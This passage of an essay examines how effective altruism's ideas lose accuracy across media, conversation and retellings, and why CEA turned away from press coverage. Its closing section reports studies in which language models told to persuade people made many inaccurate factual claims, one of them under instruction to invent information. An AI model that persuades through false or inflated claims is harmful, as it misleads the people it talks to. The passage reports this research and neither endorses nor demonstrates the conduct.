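Vaughan's second concern was that people could accept a simplified version of the ideas and call themselves effective altruists without changing how they gave. In 2017, for example, a "high impact cause" meant a problem that was large in scope, relatively neglected and potentially solvable, with strong arguments or evidence behind it. Vaughan imagined that the phrase might come to mean a problem with some evidence behind it and some plausible ways to help. That definition leaves out scope and neglect, so nearly any charity could meet it. American pet shelters would qualify as easily as advocacy against factory farming.

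Vaughan claimed only that if this was a serious worry, low-fidelity messages would make it significantly worse.

A fully diluted movement would be hard to tell from a triumphant one on Cotton-Barratt's chart. Nearly everyone would have heard of it and approve of it, though they would no longer be approving of the same thing. The two harms Vaughan describes therefore have opposite effects on a movement's popularity. An altered idea can put people off, or it can be so agreeable that they accept it without changing anything. A movement could suffer both harms, since different messages can have different effects, but a remedy for one may worsen the other. Cotton-Barratt noticed this when considering whether a movement should drop its less popular ideas, which could be a powerful way to grow but might leave the movement worth much less.

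In Vaughan's main example of low fidelity, earning to give, simplification made the idea more extreme rather than diluting it. The simplified version was "Forget your dreams. Earn to give." This is more demanding than 80,000 Hours' advice ever was, and nobody could mistake it for common opinion.

Members of the movement had already argued about this in January 2016, in the comments on *Notice what arguments aren't made (but don't necessarily go and make them)* (Wiblin, 2016). Wiblin pointed out that the most popular posts on the movement's forum tended to flatter readers and make their authors look virtuous. One commenter worried that such incentives would dilute effective altruism until it was much like mainstream altruism. Another thought this extremely unlikely, and argued that highly intellectual and idealistic movements more often become too extreme, as some socialist groups did. A third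 had looked at several movements, including communism, women's rights and climate activism, and thought that their core ideas were slowly replaced by ideas that were easier to understand and spread, which could be milder or more radical. The third commenter called this a gut judgement, but it fits the history of earning to give better than the first commenter's prediction of dilution does.

*Movement collapse scenarios* (2019) describes a more dramatic form of dilution. In this scenario, newcomers who don't understand the core concepts join in large numbers and misapply them or use them for political ends, until "It's effective!" is about as informative as "It's healthy!" The original members couldn't escape this by carrying on under another name, because the people they needed to talk to would still interpret them through the mainstream version.

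The post also concedes that widespread uptake might do enough good to outweigh the harm from altered ideas. If large parts of society made slightly better decisions about global poverty or animal welfare, that could matter more than the state of the original movement. The post considers this plausible for those two causes but very unlikely for existential risk, where success may depend on the ideas of relatively few people. A donor who switches to a somewhat better charity does some good whatever they think "effective" means, but someone who sets research priorities based on a slogan may do none.

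### Are first impressions hard to reverse?

80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, by Wiblin and Howie Lempel, gives several reasons to think that people don't readily replace a poor account of effective altruism with a better one. Both harms could therefore last. Most people who hear of a group will only ever give it a tiny amount of attention, so there may be no second chance to explain. Journalists draw on earlier coverage. Names are hard to change, and 80,000 Hours expects it would struggle to abandon the term "effective altruism" even if it wanted to. A group that states its beliefs also attracts people who agree with them, which makes the beliefs harder to revise. Higher fidelity wouldn't prevent this last effect, which would occur even if the group had explained itself perfectly.

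There is some experimental evidence that wrong impressions can survive many chances to correct them. *Missing out by pursuing rewarding outcomes* (Harris, 2023) reports two studies of 100 people each, in which participants repeatedly chose between two options to gain rewards. Mistaken early impressions could leave people with a lasting bias towards the worse option. But choosing between two options in a laboratory is very different from forming an opinion of a social movement, and these participants had come to like an option too much, while Todd was worried about people who liked the movement too little. Those people may be harder to reach, because someone who has lost interest stops looking for more information.

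A single word can settle the first impression, as Todd's argument about China illustrates. The Chinese name people first used for effective altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. A possible translation of "existential risk" was very close to the title of a computer game. Even a perfect translation could fix the wrong ideas in place, because the originals went out of date. *Doing Good Better* was less than three years old, and Todd already considered it too focused on donations and global health.

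A commenter strongly agreed, describing the Effective Altruism Foundation's experience in Germany and Switzerland. The foundation had found it hard to correct the impression that effective altruism was only about donating, or that it was mainly Peter Singer's philosophy in practice. Many German-language articles brought up Singer's views on infanticide. Members who gave interviews could usually explain the movement well, but reporters kept asking them about charitable donations.

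David Moss, who works on the movement's surveys, was less convinced. In a reply to Todd, he accepted that the English-speaking public might never lose its early impressions, but asked whether the same was true of committed members and small groups who had read *Doing Good Better*, since they might update easily. He also objected to waiting until the message was right. He argued that members would probably want to revise the next version of their ideas a few years later as well, so waiting would mean several years without a message in return for a somewhat better one.

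Another commenter suggested that an incomplete first impression might help. Advertising seldom persuades people immediately, but it makes a product feel familiar the next time they see it, and media coverage could do the same for effective altruism. In that case, some lock-in might be worth accepting. An organiser from the Czech Republic, where a group had gone ahead with outreach, recommended combining a very short message in the mass media with a few translated articles to point people in the right direction and conferences for most of the detail. When Todd asked how accurately the Czech press had portrayed the movement, the organiser said it had gone reasonably well, with one exception.

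Todd agreed that the argument is weaker where people already have the wrong idea. Todd wrote that *Doing Good Better* now caused fewer problems in English because those misconceptions had already taken hold, whereas in a new country they had not. But if only 1 to 3 per cent of people have really heard of effective altruism, most English speakers have no first impression of it, and a careless campaign could still give them a bad one. By January 2022 Todd thought the movement was in a better position to do mass outreach than in 2018, but still wished its introductory materials were more up to date.

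## How CEA moved from mass media to in-depth engagement

CEA sought press coverage before it moved away from mass media. In *Effective Altruism Outreach needs your donations this Christmas!*, Bowerman (2014) tried to raise £139,000 for a new team within CEA that would coordinate the launch of two books in 2015, MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do*. The team wanted effective altruism to become so well known that anyone hosting a media discussion about charity would feel they had to include its perspective. Writing and marketing MacAskill's book alone would take at least a year of one person's time.

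The team already had one experience of publicity to learn from. In August 2014 MacAskill wrote an article for Quartz criticising the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people tipped iced water over themselves to raise money for a disease charity. The article got 30 times as many views as his median article. MacAskill (2015) estimated its effects in *Assessing EA Outreach’s media coverage in 2014*. About 10,000 readers clicked through to GiveWell. Using GiveWell's 2013 accounts, he estimated that they donated an average of $2.78 each, or $27,800 in total. Another 9,000 or so went to Giving What We Can, where three people took the pledge and mentioned an online article. MacAskill valued their pledges at about $1 million, though he doubted that all three had meant his article.

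A reader thought $2.78 was much too high. MacAskill found that plausible, but replied that a generous figure was the cautious choice because he was arguing that the short-run benefits didn't justify the effort. Perhaps one article in twenty would be this successful. He expected most of the value to come later, through contacts, credibility and practice with the media. Earlier coverage of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours had produced smaller immediate results than one would expect, but had led to some very valuable relationships.

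MacAskill also thought that the article was hasty and "unnecessarily snarky", and worried that this had helped it spread. People share things that annoy them, and they can read whatever they like into a vague claim. This is close to the fidelity model, which came two years later. But Vaughan blamed channels that have no room for nuance, while MacAskill suspected that readers reward writers for leaving it out. His remedy was to write longer and more rigorous articles for the same kinds of outlet. Media attention remained a core part of the team's strategy for 2015, though he called it an experiment.

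### The book campaign

The team hired a public relations firm for Singer's book and sent advance copies to more than 100 journalists. By the end of 2015, Effective Altruism Outreach had helped sell more than 17,000 copies of the two books, and The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and NPR had covered them. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's later *Fundraising for 2017*, *Doing Good Better* sold about 22,900 copies in Britain, the United States and Germany in twelve months. Since July 2015, 143 people had taken the Giving What We Can pledge after first hearing of the organisation in the book, or 12 per cent of everyone who joined in that time.

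This was a good result by the measure CEA then used. CEA valued the past year's 945 pledges at $357 million, or about $378,000 each, which would make the book's 143 pledges worth about $54 million. But it is hard to know how many of those pledges to credit to the press. Books are among the channels Vaughan favours, and newspaper coverage was a way of advertising this one. Someone who took the pledge after reading *Doing Good Better* might have found it through a review, a friend or a bookshop, so the book could have been well worth writing even if the publicity campaign was a waste of money.

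CEA thought that most of the book's value came from introductions to influential people. Its staff had met wealthy donors and founders one to one, mostly through MacAskill's public work. After one introduction, a donor gave $700,000 to a charity they believed was four times more effective than their original choice.

No one had expected articles to be enough on their own, either. Giving What We Can (2015) planned to use the publicity from that year's books to set up local chapters and to encourage people individually to take the pledge. Bowerman's *Effective altruism outreach plans* had earlier described outreach as a four-stage process, adapted from a model he had used as a volunteer on Barack Obama's energy and environment policy. Marketers call this kind of model a funnel. Many people enter at the top, where they first hear of something, and fewer go on to each later stage, such as attending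 a meeting or changing career. An article at the top only has to get suitable people to the next stage without putting off too many others, so it doesn't have to explain everything.

### Mixed results

By late 2016, at least one person at CEA had concluded that most press coverage didn't bring people into the movement. An update from .impact, a group that supported about 300 local effective altruism groups, had credited media outreach with doing so, citing a TED talk by Singer and MacAskill's appearance on Sam Harris's podcast. A CEA staff member, whose comment appears anonymously, replied that these were the best outcomes rather than typical ones. The staff member said that the campaign for MacAskill's book had produced "mixed results (unclear if it was worth it)", and that attempts to promote Giving What We Can in the media hadn't been particularly successful either.

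The staff member said that CEA now sought media coverage only when the audience was large and promising and the format allowed it to explore the ideas in depth, as podcasts do. Mass media articles had consistently produced little benefit, and CEA worried about presenting effective altruism to a large audience without room to explain it. That worry is the central idea of the fidelity model, which Vaughan's post described about half a year later.

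The comment contains no figures, and the staff member based it partly on a previous job, where outside public relations firms had achieved little. Around the same time, a reader of the Centre for Effective Altruism's fundraising appeal complained that CEA had been "exceedingly slow to embrace metrics" for its outreach. The reader couldn't tell, for example, why CEA had decided to give away copies of *Doing Good Better*. CEA replied that it tested and measured everything internally, but agreed that it needed better data on the community as a whole. Outsiders therefore had little way to check whether the press campaign had failed or only disappointed the people who ran it.

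### A merger, and plans that pulled the other way

CEA also reorganised in July 2016, merging most of its teams into two divisions, one for community and outreach and the other for special projects, mostly research and policy. The second division lasted less than a year. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, February 2017* (2017) announced that it would close its service advising philanthropists, which had moved less money than expected. Its policy work went to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a planned academic institute moved fully into the university. That left CEA to concentrate on the effective altruism community.

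CEA said it merged because of poor coordination and too many projects, problems that had little to do with press coverage. But the merger did turn several teams with their own strategies into one organisation with a single strategy.

That strategy still included reaching many people. For 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism expected to spend about $1,500 a month on Facebook "retargeting", which shows ads to people who have already visited a website. At around $2 per newsletter subscriber, this would bring in about 750 subscribers a month. CEA thought it could spend another $140,000 on giving away *Doing Good Better*, and that it could easily double or triple the number of new visitors to its website. It was also pleased that more than 150 newspapers had covered a report on global catastrophes that it had written with another foundation.

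The advertisements were compatible with the fidelity model because new subscribers received a series of emails explaining the movement's core ideas. But the plan to triple web traffic suggests that CEA was not mainly worried about growing too fast.

CEA also had mixed results with in-depth engagement. In the summer of 2016 it ran the Pareto Fellowship, an eight-week programme of training and projects for 18 people, chosen from nearly 500 applicants. It decided not to repeat the programme in that form, because each place cost too much for the changes that fellows made to their plans. The reader who complained about metrics knew several applicants who had found the fellowship unprofessional and become less involved afterwards. Yet CEA came away "more excited" about mentoring and training promising people. It looked for cheaper ways to do something similar, although it had responded to disappointing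 press coverage by doing less with the press. CEA may have had good reasons to treat the two differently, since it could shorten a fellowship more easily than it could get newspapers to run longer articles, but the difference suggests that its faith in personal contact didn't rest only on results.

### What changed in 2017

In May 2017 Vaughan listed three changes CEA had made because of the fidelity model, "along with other models and observations". CEA had moved away from mass media and towards books and podcasts. It was putting more effort into conferences and local groups, where people could meet and talk through their disagreements. And it had become more interested in giving its ideas academic credibility.

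Most of the academic work soon moved outside CEA. The new institute, by then called the Global Priorities Institute, became part of Oxford University, and MacAskill stopped running CEA to focus on academic work and public engagement. CEA's own researchers found they couldn't reliably produce important new ideas, and switched to explaining existing ones. They rewrote the movement's online introduction and collected research that had been scattered across personal blogs.

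In 2016, CEA held one large Effective Altruism Global conference, with more than 1,000 people. It reported holding three in 2017, with more than 1,600 people in total, and supporting four smaller conferences organised by local groups, which about 500 more people attended. At the London conference, CEA tried offering less introductory material and more for people who were already involved. Staff also met about a third of those attending for short individual conversations.

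A new Individual Outreach Team ran these meetings, led by Vaughan, who had previously helped run the team behind the book campaign. After the London conference, the team took around 30 highly engaged people on a retreat to think through their careers. It had decided beforehand that the retreat would be a success if one person made a major change of plan, and four did. Three moved from earning to give to working directly on a problem, and one changed their research direction. For 2018, the team planned about one retreat every three months, along with weekly or fortnightly mentoring.

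There is only weak evidence that the retreat caused the four major changes among its 30 participants. The people invited were already deeply involved, and anyone who spends a weekend reconsidering their career may be close to changing it anyway. CEA had no comparison group, such as similar applicants who stayed at home. It also counted the changes immediately after the retreat, before anyone could know whether they would last or turn out to be improvements. CEA acknowledged that some might have happened later without the retreat, and that some might prove less valuable than they seemed.

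The conference surveys have further problems. In 2016, 14 per cent of respondents to a follow-up survey said the conference had significantly changed their life plans, but only about 90 people responded, so this was about 13 people out of more than 1,000. In 2017 the figure was again 14 per cent in San Francisco, and 28 per cent in London. CEA had changed the questions between conferences, so the rise may mean very little. Even a real change of plans doesn't measure fidelity, since a misunderstanding can also change someone's plans.

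CEA made a similar change to its work with local groups. It stopped offering basic support to all of them and gave more time to the most established, partly because other organisations could now help the rest. There had been over 70 groups the year before. With help from volunteers, CEA now held regular video calls with 35, and it offered group leaders internships in its Oxford office. It also stopped judging groups mainly by how many pledges they produced, and began to count how many members they referred to 80,000 Hours for careers advice. Groups had made 25 referrals so far that academic year, and 15 of those people had received advice or were going to.

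As recently as the previous December, CEA had used pledges as one of its main measures of success. It now encouraged people to try giving for a short period before pledging, and to treat the pledge as a serious lifelong commitment. It reported that membership of Giving What We Can had grown by 35 per cent in 2017, compared with 58 per cent over the same part of 2016, and attributed the slowdown to this change.

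The percentages make the slowdown look larger than it was. In 2017, 848 people joined, compared with 850 in the same part of 2016. The growth rate fell because the society had grown from 1,460 members at the start of 2016 to 2,430 a year later. To keep growing at 58 per cent, it would have needed about 1,400 new members. CEA recruited almost as many people with less effort, perhaps because its earlier effort had achieved little or because a larger movement now brought in people who would once have needed persuading.

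The totals also don't match. Adding 850 to 1,460 gives 2,310, which is 120 short of 2,430. The most likely explanation is that each year's count stops in mid-December, when CEA published its review, and so misses anyone who joined over Christmas and New Year. According to CEA's earlier figures, membership grew by about 160 in December 2015 alone, from about 1,300 to 1,460.

### How much of this was fidelity?

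The 2017 review explains most of these choices without mentioning fidelity. It gives more weight to the idea that impact is "heavy-tailed", meaning that a small number of people may produce a large share of the good the community does. *CEA's 2018 strategy* (2018) explains this by treating the good a person does as the product of their resources (such as money and skills), the proportion they devote to helping others, and how efficiently they use that proportion. Because these factors multiply, people can differ enormously in how much good they do. Someone with ten times the resources of another person, who devotes twice the share and uses it three times as well, will do 60 times as much good.

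If that is right, it makes sense to spend a weekend with 30 carefully chosen people, even if newspapers report the movement's ideas accurately. CEA applied the same argument to groups, guessing that the most engaged groups might be worth many times more than the average one. It also suspected that the next Peter Singer would want to meet a very particular set of people, and might never attend a local group or a conference.

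But a heavy tail doesn't clearly count against mass media. Organisers can't always tell in advance who the exceptional people are, and one way to find them is to reach many people and see who responds. CEA believed this had happened with *Doing Good Better*, and that the book's greatest value had come from a few introductions. MacAskill had said much the same about earlier press coverage.

The movement's needs had also changed greatly. Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely aligned with effective altruism, was by then granting hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so CEA thought directing money to the right projects was more useful than finding more donors. It wanted people who could do full-time research or policy work, especially on the long-term future. It thought AI was probably the most significant known threat to humanity's survival. If advanced AI was less than ten years away, the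 most useful people would be highly talented researchers and policymakers. If it was further off, there would be time to build a community that could change its priorities. In either case, CEA's plans did not depend on thousands of new people giving a tenth of their salaries.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) argued that people working in a field with few established methods must decide for themselves what to do, so they need to understand a complicated set of ideas. It cited Vaughan's post to explain why those ideas are hard to spread accurately and why long-form and face-to-face communication might be necessary. The need for researchers gave CEA a reason to care about fidelity that it would not have had if it still mainly wanted donations.

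CEA would probably have given up most press work even without the fidelity model, because the returns were poor. The heavy-tail argument would still have led it to create something like the Individual Outreach Team, and a shortage of researchers would still have made pledges less important. The fidelity model better explains why CEA made an exception for podcasts. The Sam Harris episode had more than 400,000 downloads, so its audience was neither small nor carefully selected. An organisation that only wanted to meet a few exceptional people would have had no special reason to prefer the podcast to a newspaper with the same readership, but one worried about losing nuance would. CEA may also have made the exception because the podcast seemed to work.

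The timing fits this reading. *Media Coverage*, on MacAskill's website, dates the Harris episode to August 2016, a few months before the anonymous comment. *Revisiting EA's media policy* reports an impression that the fidelity model was unofficial policy at CEA well before 2017. That is probably true of late 2016 but harder to believe of early 2015, when CEA was sending hundreds of books to journalists.

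### Speaking to journalists

CEA couldn't stop journalists from taking an interest, and by 2017 it had written a guide to help local groups host them at events. In its general media guidance, CEA is more cautious and warns that interviews can create misunderstandings or a bad impression of effective altruism, and that giving one without training and practice is "very risky". It had heard from ten groups or individuals that year who were deciding whether to take part in a story. It had no full-time media staff, but offered to look into journalists' previous work, connect people with advisers and hold practice interviews.

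CEA suggests that people approached by a journalist find out what the journalist already knows, what the story's angle is, and whether a less informed article will run without them. It doesn't tell them to refuse interviews, but it recommends politely declining to be interviewed on the spot, replying quickly because journalists have deadlines, and assuming that anything said before, during or after an interview may appear in print. "Off the record" means different things to different journalists, and people can't apply it to remarks they have already made.

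CEA's advice on what to say is to choose one to three points, practise making them quotable, and return to them even if this makes the conversation awkward. It advises against explaining a complex new area of research that people haven't learned to describe clearly. Someone who follows this advice will leave out most of effective altruism but have some control over which parts reach readers. In Vaughan's terms, this gives up breadth and depth, though preparing for misunderstandings in advance makes up for some of the missing feedback.

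Commenters also warned about denials, because someone who tells a reporter that effective altruism isn't a cult may find the word "cult" in the article. One had seen the word in the subheading of an otherwise favourable piece. Another had learned in media training that a friendly reporter may not be able to prevent this, because the sub-editor usually insists on choosing the heading.

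## Whether long and personal channels carry ideas more accurately

CEA's turn towards conferences, retreats and podcasts relied on Vaughan's ranking of channels, which puts long personal conversations near the top and the mass media near the bottom. Vaughan cited no research for the ranking. But since at least 1932, psychologists have been testing how messages change as people pass them on, and more recently economists and political scientists have tested this too.

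### Messages passed down a chain

The usual method is a controlled version of the telephone game. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes it in detail. The first person recalls some original material, and each later person recalls only the previous person's version. Researchers run several chains from the same material to distinguish systematic changes from one person's lapse.

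Frederic Bartlett, the Cambridge psychologist who devised the method, used material ranging from Native American folk tales to descriptions of sporting events. The material became much shorter as it passed along the chain, until only the gist remained. His English participants also made the folk tales more familiar, dropping supernatural events that made no sense to them or substituting ordinary ones. Bartlett concluded that people seldom copy a message from memory, and instead keep the gist and rebuild the rest from what they already know. The folk tales survived better than his other material, and he thought this was because everyone already knows how stories are usually structured. Later experiments have largely confirmed his findings.

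The standard version of the method is a poor test of conversation because nobody can ask a question. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) is a better test because it let people talk. The researchers ran 15 chains of about ten people each on triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent that the participants knew nothing about. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six press articles with differing views, then discussed triclosan with a second person for as long as they liked. The first person then left, and the second talked to a third, and so on down the chain. The researchers transcribed every conversation and identified 61 separate pieces of information in them.

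In the chain described most fully, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of these reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which survived. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53 per cent of what came up in one chain's first conversation was missing from another's, and by the tenth position this rose to 87 per cent. One group ended up concentrating on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding.

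Attitudes survived retelling better than facts, so someone near the end of a chain could pick up the previous speaker's worry with very few of the reasons for it. The researchers' fitted curves imply that by the tenth position the number of alarming statements had fallen to about 24 per cent of its starting level, and the number of reassuring ones to about 11 per cent. Speakers who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts, though the correlation was weak. Listeners shifted their views a little under halfway towards the balance of what they heard.

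These conversations should have conveyed information accurately according to Vaughan's four components, since people talked face to face, had no time limit, and could ask whatever they wanted. Yet most of the content was lost. This result fits the model poorly, but the experiment wasn't a fair test of it. Vaughan had in mind a conversation with someone who knows the subject, and nobody in these chains did after the first link. The experiment also had no comparison group that received the information another way.

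Tan (2011), in *Cultural transmission in the laboratory*, compared chains in which neighbours could talk freely as they passed on a story with chains in which they couldn't. Both kinds of chain lost details, but people recalled the story more accurately when they could interact. Most listeners asked for clarification or showed that they were following, and narrators with more engaged listeners recalled the story better. This is good evidence for Vaughan's feedback component.

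### A friend's summary or the article itself

Vaughan also preferred conversation to newspapers, but the evidence for that preference is less favourable. In *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson (2019) asked 492 people to read a Reuters article about American economic growth in early 2017 and write what they would tell someone about it. News articles on the subject averaged 583 words, and the messages averaged 37. Republicans, whose party held the presidency, described the economy more favourably than Democrats did. About three-quarters of participants said they were trying to inform the reader objectively, and under 2 per cent said they were trying to mislead.

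Carlson then gave about 1,000 other people a quiz of six true-or-false statements before and after they read either the article or one of the messages. Those who read the article improved by about 0.4 of a question, significantly more than those who read a message. But when the message came from a supporter of the reader's own party who knew more than the reader did, the improvement was statistically indistinguishable from that of the article's readers. When Carlson examined party and knowledge separately, only the writer's greater knowledge made a difference.

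People learned more from an ordinary 583-word news article than from a typical peer's 37-word message, but the peer was a stranger. Carlson (2019), in *Learning about politics from others gives you less information*, points out that real conversations are between people who know each other and can ask follow-up questions. The result is compatible with Vaughan's model because the article has more depth than the message. It does count against the looser idea that people pass on ideas more accurately than the press does.

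The finding about knowledgeable writers suggests a gap in the model, because none of Vaughan's components covers how much the speaker knows. A conference with experts and a local group of newcomers might offer the same breadth, depth, setting and feedback, but teach people very different things. The finding is a little shaky, though, because it disappears under definitions of "more knowledgeable" that ignore how much the reader knew at the start. Readers who did badly on the first quiz were more likely to get a writer who knew more than they did, and they also had more room to improve.

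All the gains were small. Across all the groups, the average score rose from 3.33 to 3.54 out of six, when guessing would give an average of three. Even people who had just read the whole article took in little of it, perhaps because few of them cared about quarterly growth figures. People who choose to spend a weekend at a conference probably pay more attention.

Organisers may also want more than accuracy. According to WashU's *Through the Grapevine*, a notice of Carlson's later book of the same name, political information becomes sparser, more biased and less accurate as it passes from person to person, but also more mobilising. CEA judged its retreat by how many people changed their plans, and conversation could change many people's plans even if it conveyed ideas inaccurately.

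### Why the qualifications go first

Vaughan most wanted to protect nuance, and some parts of a message are lost much more easily than others. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) ran online experiments with more than 5,000 people. Some listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on. They could earn a bonus if listeners responded to their message as they would have to the original. The researchers varied whether the forecast predicted a rise or a fall, and whether the speaker seemed reliable or unreliable. Other participants heard either the original or a retelling and reported what they believed.

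A single retelling removed about 34 per cent of the information about what a forecast predicted and 91 per cent of the information about how reliable it was. Listeners thought reliable forecasts were weaker than they were and unreliable ones were stronger. Both kinds influenced them about equally.

The average retelling was half as long as the original. Even among the longest tenth, which were about as long as the original, fewer than 30 per cent mentioned reliability. When the researchers asked speakers afterwards, they remembered how reliable the forecast was and considered this as important as the prediction, but it hadn't come to mind while they were talking. The difference disappeared when the researchers put a reminder on the recording screen to mention both.

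This is a problem for Vaughan's depth component. An afternoon's conversation leaves plenty of time to explain that earning to give suits only a minority of graduates, but the speaker still has to think to say so. The listener could help by asking "How sure are you?" or "Is that true for everyone?", but in a large collection of everyday British conversations, people who asked for information virtually never asked how reliable it was. A short article can also keep the most important qualification if its author remembers it, as Gunther's article about earning to give did in about ten words.

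Reliability is only one kind of nuance, and Graeber and colleagues didn't test whether people also forget to say whom a piece of advice is for. If they do, a movement could improve fidelity with little effort by teaching its members which two or three qualifications to mention every time, whichever channel they use.

### The first conversation and the next one

Vaughan's ranking describes one meeting between a communicator and an audience, but most people who hear of an idea hear it secondhand. Suppose that each of the 30 people at CEA's 2017 retreat later described it to ten friends who had never heard of effective altruism. Then 300 of the 330 people who knew something about it would have learned it from a retelling. CEA could choose the channel for the first 30, but what the other 300 heard would depend on what those 30 remembered to say.

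Conversation is therefore the best place to correct a misunderstanding, but also the most likely place for a new one to begin. An author can't see when a reader is confused, but every reader of a book gets the same words, and a listener who half-remembers a podcast can send a friend the episode instead of summarising it. This is a reason to give people a book after a conversation, as CEA did with *Doing Good Better*, so that anyone who retells the ideas can check them against the original.

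People who first learn an idea in depth may still pass it on more accurately. Carlson's results suggest that well-informed people write more useful summaries. If so, 30 people taught thoroughly at a retreat should also retell the ideas better than 30 people who skimmed an article. The chains in the triclosan experiment began with someone who had read about the subject for 18 minutes. A chain might lose much less information if it began with someone who had studied the subject for a year and whose listeners could ask follow-up questions.

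### Ideas that drift towards familiar forms

A rival account of how ideas spread casts doubt on how much any channel can do to keep ideas accurate. The anthropologist Dan Sperber called it cultural attraction, and Nicolas Claidière and others later developed it. In this view, each person rebuilds an idea from fragments rather than receiving a copy, using what they already believe and find easy to think about. Different people therefore tend to alter an idea in the same direction, towards a form that suits human minds or a particular culture, which Sperber called an attractor.

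Bartlett's participants did this when they made the folk tales more English. Mesoudi and Whiten describe other examples. In some experiments, stories moved towards gender stereotypes as people retold them. In others, information about people's dealings with one another survived better than equivalent non-social information. Descriptions of things that break one or two basic expectations, such as a ghost that walks through walls, survived better than descriptions of ordinary or thoroughly bizarre things.

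Earning to give seems to fit this pattern. People remember a young trader who gives away half his pay because he makes a surprising story. Replaceability has no obvious character or plot. If attraction is what simplifies the idea, a longer conversation may convey both parts accurately, but the listener may still tell friends only about the trader.

Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013) analysed mathematically how quickly this kind of change happens. In their model, each person sees a number of examples produced by the previous person and estimates the average of whatever lies behind them. They combine what they see with what they expected beforehand. If those expectations follow a bell curve, standard statistics gives the weight that a person puts on the examples:

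weight = m ÷ (m + k)

Here m is the number of examples they see, and k is the number of examples their prior expectation is worth. If everyone starts with the same expectation, the original message's difference from it shrinks, on average, with each person. After n people, the average share of that difference that remains is the weight raised to the power n.

Suppose each person's expectation counts as much as one example. If each person sees only one example, the examples get a weight of a half, and about 3 per cent of the difference is left after five people. If each person sees nine examples, as with a much richer channel, the weight is 0.9, and 59 per cent is left after five people, 12 per cent after twenty, and less than 1 per cent after fifty. The richer channel slows the drift but doesn't prevent it, and people eventually believe roughly what they would have believed anyway.

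The delay may be enough for a movement, because few of its members are fifty retellings away from the source. A new member who reads the original book is only one step away, however many people passed on the recommendation. The model also assumes that people's expectations stay fixed, while courses and retreats try to change them. Someone who has spent months asking what would have happened otherwise may come to find replaceability as natural as a story. The attractor has then moved for that person, which is probably the best reason to think that in-depth engagement can have a lasting effect.

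Attraction also suggests that an example people can reconstruct may outlast a careful explanation they can't, largely regardless of the channel. Some oral folk tales have lasted for many generations because people can easily rebuild them from their general shape. Similarly, anyone who remembers the scene in MacAskill's question about whether to push aside someone giving CPR can work out the principle again.

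### Feeds that choose between versions

In a laboratory chain, everyone has to pass something on in their own words. On social media, most posts don't spread, and those that do are often exact copies, because sharing a post takes less effort than rewriting it. Copying preserves the wording but changes which version people see.

If people share one provocative, misleading post about earning to give 30 times as often as each of nine accurate ones, the misleading post will account for 30 of every 39 shares, or 77 per cent, even though 90 per cent of the posts are accurate. A factor of 30 is possible, since MacAskill's Ice Bucket Challenge article outdid his median article by that much.

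A feed that ranks posts by the reactions they attract could make this worse, because it also shows the popular version to people whose friends never shared it. Some people in the movement believe that such feeds favour the most extreme version of any idea. They promote posts that readers can react to immediately, and reasoning about counterfactual impact takes longer to follow. This is plausible, but it is hard to know how much of the effect comes from the ranking. People also share things that annoy them without an algorithm, and a platform that ranked by listening time might favour a long podcast over a slogan. To measure the effect of ranking, a researcher could show some people a ranked feed and others the same accounts in date order, then test what each group understood.

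### Conversation with a chatbot

Long conversations used to be scarce because each one took up a knowledgeable person's time. AI chatbots remove that limit because they can discuss many ideas in detail, answer questions and respond to misunderstandings with millions of people at once. They look like an excellent channel when judged by Vaughan's components.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, instructing each model to persuade its participant of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o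 remained. Part of conversation's advantage may come from length, since nine minutes of conversation can hold many more arguments than 200 words.

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, using an AI system that they had validated against professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. But the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive instruction, to use plenty of facts and evidence, reduced the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. In the most persuasive combinations of model and settings, chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of these were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims per conversation and 16 per cent inaccurate.

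The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more convincing. More likely, a model gets more facts wrong when it produces as many as possible. These conversations had breadth, depth and instant feedback, but many of the details were false. Vaughan's components presuppose a communicator who knows the ideas and wants to convey them accurately.

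Hackenburg and colleagues asked their models to persuade, and a chatbot asked to explain effective altruism fairly might do much better. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so the error rates may not apply to current ones. The study also measured whether people changed their opinions, which shows little about how well those people could explain the arguments afterwards.

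Other researchers have tried to measure learning. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who used a chatbot that gave voting advice typically agreed that they understood politics better, with a median answer of 5 on a 7-point scale. People who liked AI or used chatbots every day were more likely to report this, so some may have been expressing their approval of the technology. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) describes a better design, used in the United States and India. Participants answered questions about a political issue before and after discussing it with a chatbot, and separately rated their own understanding of it. Researchers can therefore identify people who become more confident without learning anything.

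*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes a problem that remains even with a good test of knowledge. Researchers can randomly decide who talks to a chatbot, but they can't decide what the person will say to it. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll will have very different conversations with the same system. The experiment shows the effect of being offered a conversation, but without further assumptions it can't show which part of the conversation was responsible. The same problem affects any attempt to score "conversation" as a single channel, whether or not a chatbot is involved.

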